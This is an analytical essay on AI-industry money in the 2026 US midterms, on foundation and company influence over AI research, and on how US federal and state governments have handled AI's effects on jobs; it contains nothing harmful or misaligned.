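Before the 2026 midterm elections, the AI industry's investors copied a method from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, had spent heavily in 2024 to reward friendly candidates and punish critics. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argues that the evidence that Fairshake swung elections is weak, and that the super PAC's influence came mostly from its reputation. If so, the method may work mainly by frightening politicians.

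Leading the Future, a group launched in August 2025, wants a single, light set of national AI rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), its supporters include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who gave $25 million, while another $100 million is tied to a16z. OpenAI says it is independent of the group, though OpenAI's head of global policy reportedly helped conceive it. A few people supply most of the money. Leading the Future (2026) reported raising $25.2 million between January and March, and about half of that came from a single $12.5 million donation by Marc Andreessen in February, according to Citation Needed, a site that tracks the network.

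The group claimed $140 million in commitments, but by 14 October it had received just under $76 million, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. By then it had also passed $47 million to other committees, which then bought advertisements, so adding the transfers to the advertising spending counts the same dollars twice.

Two former members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, founded the rival network, Public First, which supports stricter rules. It consists of a nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs, including one for Democrats called Jobs and Democracy. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Many reporters assumed that the first gift would pay for election advertisements, but Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred this. Neither the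 company nor the group had said so until Transformer asked about the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Both had a reason to stay silent, because candidates who expected a rich ally might be more willing to support regulation. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it on elections, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

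Anthropic's requirement that its gift pay only for public education probably matters less than it seems to. A nonprofit of Public First Action's type may not make electioneering its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that it must spend less than half its money on elections. If the group had $40 million from other donors, it could spend just under $20 million on elections. If Anthropic then added $40 million for public education, the group could spend nearly all of the other $40 million on elections and stay under the limit. That is about twice as much as before, even though none of Anthropic's own money would go to campaigns.

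Public First Action had also passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to its super PACs by the spring, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. That is awkward for a group that lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. Named donors to the super PACs included Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000.

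Employees also gave directly to candidates. By the end of March, Anthropic's staff had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000 and OpenAI's staff 162 worth more than $300,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Many of the largest donors at OpenAI seemed to work on safety. So while the company's president was funding the campaign for light rules, some of his staff were probably funding the other side, and neither side's money represents the industry as a whole.

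### What the election money bought

The biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York involving Alex Bores, a state legislator and the architect of the state's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Bores lost even though the side that favoured regulation spent nearly twice as much, yet people often cite the race as proof of what the industry's money can do. A single race cannot show how he would have done if neither side had spent anything.

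The victory also cost Leading the Future a second planned gift of $25 million, which Brockman withdrew because OpenAI's employees objected so strongly. Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised $20 million in ten days, which its organisers credited to a backlash against spending like Leading the Future's, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

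| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules | Stricter oversight |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Notable win | Defeat of Alex Bores | Election of Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 |
| Notable loss | Senator Darline Graham, South Carolina | Alex Bores |

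Leading the Future's success rate is much higher, but it backed many candidates in safe seats, where almost any nominee of the dominant party would win. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from election filings that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. He and the observers he interviewed think the groups retreated because the public had turned against AI. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports a different explanation, that Leading the Future considered primaries a better place to make candidates known and shape their views on AI.

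Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. But a group trying to block new laws can succeed with fewer allies than one trying to pass them. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a minority of sympathetic senators could be enough to block it.

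The results also give little evidence of how voters respond to warnings of catastrophe, because many advertisements did not mention AI. Leading the Future planned from the start to discuss subjects such as economic opportunity and immigration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). One of the AI networks paid for an advertisement that praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies and fighting for local jobs. In an NBC exit poll, though, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

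The spending is strong evidence against the simple claim that warnings serve the industry. a16z's founders paid for a campaign against the candidates who take talk of extinction most seriously, though the firm should have welcomed such talk if it benefited AI companies in general. Meta also put $65 million into state-level super PACs, according to Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge*. The spending doesn't rule out the narrower claim that warnings serve Anthropic. When it announced its second gift, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to "raise the salience" of AI policy, an open attempt to set the agenda, and it asked for safety tests and tighter export controls on chips. Those controls would hold back its Chinese competitors, whether or not that is why Anthropic wants them.

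Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) says AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the midterms. The center argues that this much money drowns out public concerns such as job losses. The total includes donations from people and companies that want opposing laws, so it can't show that either side got the laws it wanted. The worry about access is still reasonable, because a translator with no lobbyist or super PAC has little influence beyond her vote.

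### Foundations, fellows and family ties

The best-known funder of work on catastrophic risk from AI is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI policy fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The fellows worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics in the article feared the fellows would steer officials towards distant dangers and towards licensing rules that suited the leading companies.

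Outside groups have long paid for congressional fellows in other fields. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since the 1970s. These fellows add to an office's staff instead of taking time from its work on layoffs. But whoever pays for the fellows decides which expertise Congress gets free. If the only person in a senator's office who understands AI came through a programme financed by people who fear extinction, the senator may hear a lot about pathogens and very little about wages, even if the fellow never pushes an opinion.

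The salaries show that the funder had an opportunity to change policy. To find out whether it did, a researcher would have to compare offices that took fellows with similar offices that didn't, and count each office's proposals on safety and on jobs before and after the fellows arrived.

The funders have close ties to AI companies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation's announcement disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei, the sister of Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI. Daniela Amodei later became president of Anthropic, and Karnofsky went to work there. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led that round.

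These ties give the funders a financial reason to prefer policies that help Anthropic, and anyone weighing their advice should know about them. The ties don't show that the money produced the funders' beliefs, since Tallinn and Karnofsky were worried about advanced AI before Anthropic existed. Tallinn's institute also wants a ban on superintelligence, even though a ban would threaten the value of a stake in Anthropic.

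Critics of the warnings have funders too. The Distributed AI Research Institute began in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur. Its research director, Alex Hanna, co-wrote the complaint about "end-of-humanity hype". The Ford Foundation also supports the Algorithmic Justice League, and the European AI & Society Fund supports Abeba Birhane's laboratory. These foundations chose people who already cared about bias, surveillance and workers' rights, just as Open Philanthropy chose people who already feared catastrophe. A grant from Moskovitz's foundation is no more reason to dismiss a paper on AI takeover than a grant from Ford is to dismiss a paper on hiring software.

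The foundations that fund the critics have less obvious stakes in AI companies, though large endowments usually own technology shares. They also seem to spend much less on AI, since Open Philanthropy's single grant to OpenAI was eight times the Distributed AI Research Institute's starting funds. A larger budget can bring more people into policy discussions, which affects the agenda even when they are all honest.

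### How company money and data shape research

Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after leaving Google, where she had studied the dangers of large language models. Google says it accepted her resignation, but Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) say in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that the company fired her for refusing to retract the work. They count this among several cases in which a technology company suppressed inconvenient research or punished the researchers.

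They also describe ways a company can shape research without suppressing anything. One is "industrial selection", in which a company supports sincere people who already agree with it, as one of Wei's interviewees described. Suppose 100 economists each publish one paper a year on AI and jobs. Half use methods that tend to find large job losses, and half use methods that tend to find small ones. A company gives grants to 20 economists in the second group, who can then publish two papers a year. The field now produces 120 papers a year, and the share that find small losses has risen from 50 to 58 per cent (70 papers), although nobody has changed a result. The 20 also have longer publication lists, so they are more likely to become editors and advise governments.

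Design choices can matter as much. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a study of people who left Meta's platforms before the 2020 election, which found a 2.6 per cent fall in votes for Trump. The result was statistically significant by the usual standard but not after a correction for the number of tests, so the researchers treated it as no effect. An earlier Meta study of benefits to well-being had used a much looser standard. Researchers need to correct for multiple tests, as Hoes and Gilardi did in their experiments on extinction headlines. The problem arises when a company applies the strict rule to harms and the loose one to benefits.

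Companies also control the data. Meta gave academics a dataset that was missing nearly half of the users with identified political preferences, and several papers had used it before the problem was discovered. While outside researchers were studying the 2020 election, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content. The researchers did not disclose these measures when they published. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare them to air filters that a factory installs only while someone is measuring its pollution.

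Disclosure is also patchy. Meta's research website names more than a thousand people who received its grants or fellowships, but the team found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged the company's funding. Most academics publish more than one paper, which suggests that many recipients did not mention the money, though comparing people with papers gives only a rough measure.

Most of these examples come from social media, and AI companies may behave differently, but the same conditions are appearing in research on AI and work. Anthropic funds research on AI's economic effects and publishes its own data on how people use AI at work. This counts against the idea that companies use talk of catastrophe to keep economists from studying jobs, since the company that warns most often is paying for such research. The funding also gives Anthropic some influence over which questions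 economists ask. Its data show what people do with Claude, but not what happens to a copywriter whose former client now uses it.

The paper's idea of "industrial distraction" sounds like the distraction claim. It means funding real research that draws attention away from a product's harms. Coca-Cola paid for studies of how inactivity causes obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. Both weakened the case against the product by offering another cause for the same illness. Research on AI takeover offers no other cause for layoffs, and it points to a worse harm from the same companies. A closer match would be a company-funded study that traced job losses to interest rates or to workers' failure to retrain. The technique works because such a study might well be correct.

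### What investors' reactions can show

If the sales-pitch argument is right, warnings of catastrophe should raise the value of the companies that issue them. Economists usually test such predictions with an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the rest of the market, use that to predict its price on the day of the news, and treat the difference between the predicted and actual prices as the effect of the news.

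The 2023 statement on extinction is a poor subject for an event study. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies with no daily share price, and investors negotiate private funding rounds over weeks or months. Researchers could use listed companies such as Google or Nvidia, but other news also affects their share prices. Nvidia's shares had jumped about 24 per cent five days before the statement because the company forecast much higher sales, and its market value briefly passed $1 trillion on the day the statement appeared. A researcher who looked only at that day might attribute to the warning a rise that began with the sales forecast.

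Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on 30 November. Suppose the market rose 2 per cent that day and Anthropic's shares usually move one and a half times as much. The predicted rise would be 3 per cent, leaving almost 13 per cent to explain. But Amodei's proposals, the delay in training and OpenAI's plan all came out that day. Anthropic had also been listed too briefly for a reliable estimate of how its shares usually move. So the rise can't show which announcement investors liked.

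AI shares fell in October and November 2026, after the September warnings, so the warnings did not prevent a slump. They may not have caused it either, since investors were also worried about how AI companies would pay for their data centres and whether they would earn enough to justify the cost. Without the warnings, prices might have fallen further, or less. A better test would compare the share prices of companies whose leaders had warned of catastrophe with those of similar companies whose leaders had not, over the same days.

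The midterms are a better test of investors' expectations than the warnings, because they changed the chance of new laws. If investors expected safety rules to protect the leading AI companies from smaller rivals, the leaders' shares should have gained on those of their rivals when candidates who favour oversight won. AI shares fell in the days after the vote, which is some evidence that investors did not think regulation would be good for the industry. But NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities also voted to restrict data centres, which could explain the fall too, because a shortage of computing power would hurt both large and small companies.

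## What governments did about AI and jobs as the warnings spread

Since 2023, bills on AI safety and bills on AI and work have both stalled in Congress. A few states have passed both kinds of law, and California's governor vetoed a stronger version of each before signing a weaker one. If warnings of catastrophe had drawn governments' attention away from jobs, safety laws should have advanced while laws on AI and work stalled.

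### The unions outside the summit

Trade unions made the distraction claim directly to the British government on 30 October 2023, two days before the AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park. More than 100 signatories told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities AI affects most, according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). Connected by Data, the Open Rights Group and the TUC, the federation of British unions, organised the letter. The AFL-CIO, the TUC's American counterpart, also signed.

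The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" and complained that it focused on remote existential risks from systems built by companies that wanted to shape the rules. They listed harms people already suffered, beginning with "being fired from your job by algorithm", but did not include mass unemployment. The unions mainly wanted a say in how employers used software to hire, monitor and dismiss people. Amnesty International UK, another signatory, asked that the summit's commitments avoid "alarmist narratives" and protect people who were being harmed by automated decisions.

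The summit is a strong example for the critics because it had limited seats and sessions, and most of its discussions of risk were about dangers linked to extinction. But Sunak probably would not have called a summit on AI safety without the warnings, so the unions missed a chance to turn the new attention towards work rather than losing places they would otherwise have had.

The Paris summit in February 2025, two summits later, gives some idea of what that chance might have achieved. The French hosts made the future of work one of five themes, but the summit produced no binding commitment on jobs, and Britain and the United States declined to sign its closing statement.

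### Federal bills that count jobs

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counted six bills introduced in Congress between 15 March 2025 and 15 March 2026 that explicitly aimed to assess or address AI's effects on work. Their main purposes were to collect better data and support training. None of the six seems to have become law. GovAI is best known for research on the governance of advanced AI, so at least one institution in the safety field has also studied policy on AI and jobs.

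The most prominent of the six is U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), which the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced that November. It would require every listed company and federal agency to tell the Labor Department each quarter how many people it had laid off, hired or started retraining because of AI, and how many vacant posts it had chosen not to fill. The department would publish the results and decide which private companies must also report. The bill sets no penalty for companies that don't report.

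The bill counts only changes "substantially due" to AI, which leaves companies a lot of room to decide what qualifies. Suppose an insurer gives its 40 claims clerks a chatbot. Over the next year sales fall, six clerks leave, and the remaining 34 cope with the work. The insurer could honestly attribute the six empty posts to either the chatbot or the fall in sales. GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably measure such effects. It also doubts that training schemes could grow fast enough if AI displaced workers more quickly than earlier technologies did.

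Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) described the bill as a sign of bipartisan concern, even as the Trump administration promoted AI as a source of national strength. More bills on studying AI's effects and training workers followed a month later, according to Nextgov's *AI's impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025). Hawley had already proposed with Blumenthal, in September 2025, that the federal government test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control, so concern about catastrophe did not keep him from working on jobs.

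Warner also introduced the Workforce Transparency Act with Republican Ted Budd. Hampton Roads Messenger's *Warner, Budd Introduce Bill to Study AI Impact, Guide Lawmakers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the bill's supporters. Reporting would be voluntary and would cover which tasks people use AI for and where, but not the number of layoffs. Anthropic already publishes data on how people use Claude. The companies therefore supported a bill that would require little of them, as several did with safety laws. The Hawley–Warner bill, though, would apply to them mostly as employers and would most affect the businesses that buy AI.

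Later proposals included money for workers. On 23 October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill to set national minimum standards for unemployment insurance, a system largely run by the states. According to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026), benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 per cent, compared with up to 26 weeks now. That threshold is more than twice the November 2026 rate, so the extension would help in a crash but not in a slow decline of one occupation. The bill would also cover more kinds of workers, which could help before unemployment rose that far.

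CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes two proposals for taxing the industry. Senator Mark Kelly wants AI taxes that pay into a fund, and Representative Greg Casar wants a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI systems process and AI companies charge for. A token tax would raise more money as AI use grew, without anyone having to prove that a machine took a particular job. But it would tax a nurse's use of AI to write up notes at the same rate as a company's use of it to replace its copywriters.

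The 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, released in June 2026, covered both the safety of the most advanced models and workplace issues, including layoffs and protection for workers who raise concerns about AI, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the bill's sponsors said they wanted better forecasts of which occupations AI would affect, and disclosure when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. In July, the sponsors introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which focused on advanced models. A critic could fairly see this as putting safety ahead of jobs, though neither bill has passed.

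### What the states passed

States have done more. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counted fewer than 200 state bills on AI in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies* reports that several hundred of the 2025 bills concerned technology at work, and calls the year "something of a watershed". So bills on work multiplied while the warnings spread. Most bills fail, however, and ChatGPT would probably have prompted many of them whatever company heads had said about extinction.

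| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 951 (California) | Layoff notices must say when automation replaced the jobs, and name the functions and technology | Begins January 2027 |
| SB 947 (California) | A person must corroborate a dismissal based mainly on software | Begins July 2027 |
| SB 5 (Connecticut) | Rules on AI in employment decisions, and a study of its effect on the workforce | Signed May 2026 |
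| AI Labor Information Act (New York) | Yearly reports on jobs lost, gained or left unfilled because of AI | Passed the legislature; awaiting the governor in August 2026 |
| AI Workforce Transition Act (New Jersey) | 90 days' notice of AI layoffs and 26 extra weeks of unemployment benefit | Proposed |
| Taxes on displaced jobs (New York and Mississippi) | Employers pay when AI replaces workers | Stalled |

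California is the best test of the distraction claim because its legislature took up both AI safety and jobs. In 2025 it passed SB 53, the safety law, and a bill nicknamed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have regulated software used in hiring, promotion and dismissal. Governor Newsom signed the first and vetoed the second within weeks of each other. According to HR Dive, he said the labour bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools. A critic could cite the two decisions as a clear case of catastrophe taking priority over jobs.

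In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger safety bill than SB 53. In September 2026 he signed SB 947, a narrower No Robo Bosses Act. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the new version covers only discipline and termination, leaves out independent contractors, and mostly requires employers to notify workers after using the software, while the old one also required notice beforehand. On both AI safety and worker protection, Newsom vetoed a broad bill and signed a narrower one a year later. That looks more like a governor wary of burdening business than like one cause displacing the other.

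Newsom signed four laws on workplace technology on 30 September, according to National Law Review's *California’s Latest Employment Laws*. Three of them concern automated layoffs, surveillance in bathrooms, and AI tools that read workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reported that he criticised the lack of federal rules at a time when industry leaders were warning about AI. At least at that event, he used the warnings as a reason for the state to act.

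California's union federation sponsored the layoff-notice law, and its president called the four laws a beginning. Notices can tell workers why they lost their jobs, but they don't replace lost wages and may not give the reason. New York's labour department began asking employers in 2025 whether AI or automation had caused their mass layoffs. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, found that no notice had cited AI in the year since. She also reports that American employers blamed AI for 142,393 announced job cuts between January and November 2026, about a fifth of all cuts, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Companies seem more willing to mention AI to investors, who may welcome the savings, than to a state labour department.

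New York's legislature tried to improve on the tick box with the AI Labor Information Act. The act would cover businesses with more than 50 employees and all listed companies, with fines of up to $500 a day, according to Mondaq's *AI In The Empire State, Two Bills Could Create New Compliance Obligations* (2026). In August, labour leaders were still urging Governor Hochul to sign it, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

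The bill's sponsor, Michelle Hinchey, originally included a tax on companies that replaced workers with AI. She told National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) that people kept asking where the money would go, and "we didn't have a clean enough answer". Mississippi's proposal was a tax of up to $10,000 for each job displaced. If an employer paid that once to replace a clerk earning $45,000, the saved wages would cover it in under three months. A tax of that size might pay for retraining but would save few jobs. MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* reports that neither state's tax gained much support, and that most state proposals call for studies of AI's effect on jobs and would impose nothing immediately.

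### Sanders and the unions join the two causes

Senator Bernie Sanders has campaigned on both the threat AI poses to jobs and the risk that it causes human extinction. In October 2025 his minority staff on the Senate committee for health, education, labour and pensions published *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, which estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, including 89 per cent of fast-food and counter jobs.

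The staff got the number by giving ChatGPT the government's descriptions of occupations and asking which tasks machines could do. They acknowledged that nobody knows what will happen and that the analysis has all of ChatGPT's limitations. The method doesn't measure whether employers will find automation cheap, legal or acceptable to customers. It put the loss among software developers at 54 per cent, well below the loss among fast-food workers, although employers have adopted AI most for coding. The estimate is therefore poor evidence about jobs. It was effective at getting attention, as critics say extinction warnings are.

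The report's proposals, which were more substantial than its forecast, included a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a robot tax on large corporations, and a requirement that those corporations give workers at least 20 per cent of their stock and let them elect 45 per cent of the board. Three days later the full committee held a hearing on AI, where the sociologist Juliet Schor argued for the shorter week (Schor (2025)). The CHRO Association's *Senate Spotlights AI Regulation* reported that Democrats talked about protecting workers while Republicans stressed innovation. Sanders was in the minority, so his staff could publish proposals but he could not bring them to a vote.

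In September 2026 Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department of AI. It has not become law. Casar also wrote the token tax, so the leading sponsors of the strictest bill on extinction are also among the most active members of Congress on jobs.

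A pause in AI development could also help workers, because it would delay the systems most likely to replace them. Few other measures address both catastrophe and job loss. But a pause would not help a copywriter whose employer is satisfied with the AI already available.

Some unions had earlier sided with people warning of AI catastrophe. Jacobin's review of Garrison Lovely's book *Obsolete* notes that Elon Musk and the Service Employees International Union were, unusually, on the same side over SB 1047, against Nancy Pelosi and the investor Marc Andreessen. The bill offered little to laid-off workers such as office cleaners. In *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk* (2024), Lovely argued that the dispute over extinction and existing harms hides a more important divide, between people who want AI to be more profitable and people who want it to be more human.

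The AFL-CIO is an example of how far alliances shifted. In 2023 it signed the letter complaining that the British summit dwelt on remote existential risks. In May 2026 it helped lead more than 40 organisations in asking Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI law. The signatories listed in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) include the service employees' union and the screenwriters' guild. Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 1047, and the Future of Life Institute, which wants to ban superintelligence, also signed.

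The 2026 letter blames the lack of laws on work on employers' power over workers, the administration's attempts to block state laws, and hundreds of millions of dollars of industry spending. It does not blame talk of extinction. Campaigners have a tactical reason not to criticise their allies in a joint letter, so this omission doesn't prove that the unions have changed their minds. But groups that thought warnings of catastrophe were a main obstacle to labour law would be unlikely to recruit the best-known source of those warnings.

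The Alliance for Secure AI, one of the safety groups now suing the AI companies, also supported the voluntary Workforce Transparency Act, and its chief executive called on legislators to do more than collect data.

### The companies' own forecasts about jobs

The heads of AI companies have warned about job losses as well as extinction. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent in one to five years. The forecast spread quickly in Congress. Staff for Sanders, a socialist, quoted it in their report. Hawley, a Republican, gave the same range for unemployment within five years while promoting his bill with Warner, and attributed it to experts, according to Giella. If Amodei has influenced what Congress pays attention to, he has drawn some of its attention to jobs.

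Critics suspect that these forecasts are marketing too, and their case is stronger here than on extinction because customers can calculate savings from a forecast that AI will replace workers, but not from a warning that AI may kill everyone. Suppose a company employs 100 junior analysts at $60,000 each, or $6 million a year. If an AI executive says that AI can do half their work, the company could expect to save $3 million a year in salaries, or $2 million if the AI costs $1 million.

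Some firms openly pitch AI as a replacement for workers. Sanders's staff found that a company called Artisan advertised with the slogan "stop hiring humans", and that Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work, described its potential market in terms of workers' total income. Amodei presented his forecast as a danger, but employers and workers can react to it very differently.

The forecast has also hurt the industry. It gave politicians a number to cite when arguing for taxes and compulsory reporting, and it made AI look like a threat to voters. It can also be checked, which a warning about extinction mostly can't. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) puts US unemployment at 4.0 per cent in November 2026. The earliest date in Amodei's forecast has therefore passed without the rise he described, although the latest is not until 2030.

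Companies have also proposed remedies. In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, that suggested a public wealth fund, a tax system that relies less on wages, and trials of a 32-hour week without loss of pay. A public wealth fund owns investments on behalf of citizens and can pay them a share of the returns, as Alaska's does with its oil money. Some of this closely resembles what Sanders's staff had proposed six months earlier. The main difference is that Sanders would compel large companies to hand over stock and board seats, while OpenAI offered ideas for public discussion.

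One way to tell whether a company is serious about a proposal or only offering reassurance is to check whether it spends money on it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying reports for July to September 2026 mention neither OpenAI's proposed wealth fund nor Anthropic's proposed wage insurance. Both companies did back Warner and Budd's bill to collect data on jobs, but they proposed their more expensive ideas only in essays.

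### What the employment figures show

Congress has been cautious partly because displacement has been hard to find. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but found no similar loss across the workforce. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment.

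The two studies come from countries with very different employment laws, so a local quirk is less likely to explain the pattern. Other factors may still have contributed. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada found youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, as it would if employers were hiring fewer beginners in general.

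Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with around 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals across the US in an ordinary month. The pace has risen sharply in 2026, though some companies are probably using AI as an excuse. Goldman also estimates that data centres have added 319,000 construction jobs above the trend. That is more than the number of layoffs, but a customer service agent laid off in Ohio can't easily become an electrician in Texas.

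Layoff notices, the most popular remedy and the subject of the laws in California and Connecticut, cannot record a graduate who got no job offer. They will therefore miss most of the losses so far if those fall mainly on young people whom companies never hire. The Hawley–Warner bill and New York's act are better designed for this because they count unfilled posts. Wyden's longer benefits might also miss many beginners, since people usually need to have worked before they can claim unemployment insurance.

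### Other reasons for weak labour policy

Legislators have a respectable reason to wait, because the evidence is disputed. Experts told Roll Call (*Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts*, 2026) that the biggest change may be in the tasks people do at work rather than in mass unemployment. As GovAI fairly describes the dilemma, overreacting would waste money, and underpreparing would leave workers without support when they needed it.

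But experts also dispute the risk of catastrophe, and the federal government acted on advanced models anyway. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the Trump administration asked developers in June 2026 to submit advanced models for voluntary review and imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public. It also asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model. It did nothing comparable for workers that month. This is the best federal evidence for the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract from economic policy, though much of the difference comes from the tools available. A president can order export restrictions on national security grounds, while extending unemployment benefits requires money from Congress.

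Business opposition explains more of what happened in the states. Newsom objected to the first No Robo Bosses Act because of the burdens it would place on companies. In New York, Oliver Roberts, a law lecturer who worked on the revised reporting bill, said removing the tax was essential because companies should not pay a penalty for adopting technology that makes them more productive. Similar objections weakened rules on other harms. Colorado repealed its broad AI law in May 2026 and replaced it with more limited requirements, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). New York City's earlier law on AI in hiring is still in force, but few employers comply with it, according to MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026).

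Trump added to the pressure in December 2025 by ordering a task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome" and telling officials to look into withholding broadband money. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, found that 29 states had enacted AI laws by July 2026, compared with 39 by the same point in 2025. The number of laws fell only from 121 to 109, so he thinks the order may have changed which states legislated, and on what subjects, more than how much they legislated.

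By his count, states had also passed 14 laws on companion chatbots and 28 on data centres by July, subjects that the order had largely exempted from challenge. Only Illinois was about to pass a safety law for the most advanced models. If another AI issue took state legislators' time away from jobs in 2026, it was much more likely to be children's chatbots or electricity bills than extinction.

Congress was also neglecting American labour law long before anyone at an AI company signed a statement about superintelligence, so such warnings did not start the neglect. The federal law on notice of mass layoffs dates from 1988, and the Fair Warning Act, which House Democrats introduced in late 2025, would be its first major rewrite, according to Mondaq's *Congress Proposes Major Overhaul Of WARN*. It would cover companies with 50 employees instead of 100 and count part-timers. Congress last raised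 the federal minimum wage in 2009, and Sanders's staff calculate that it has since lost more than 32 per cent of its value.
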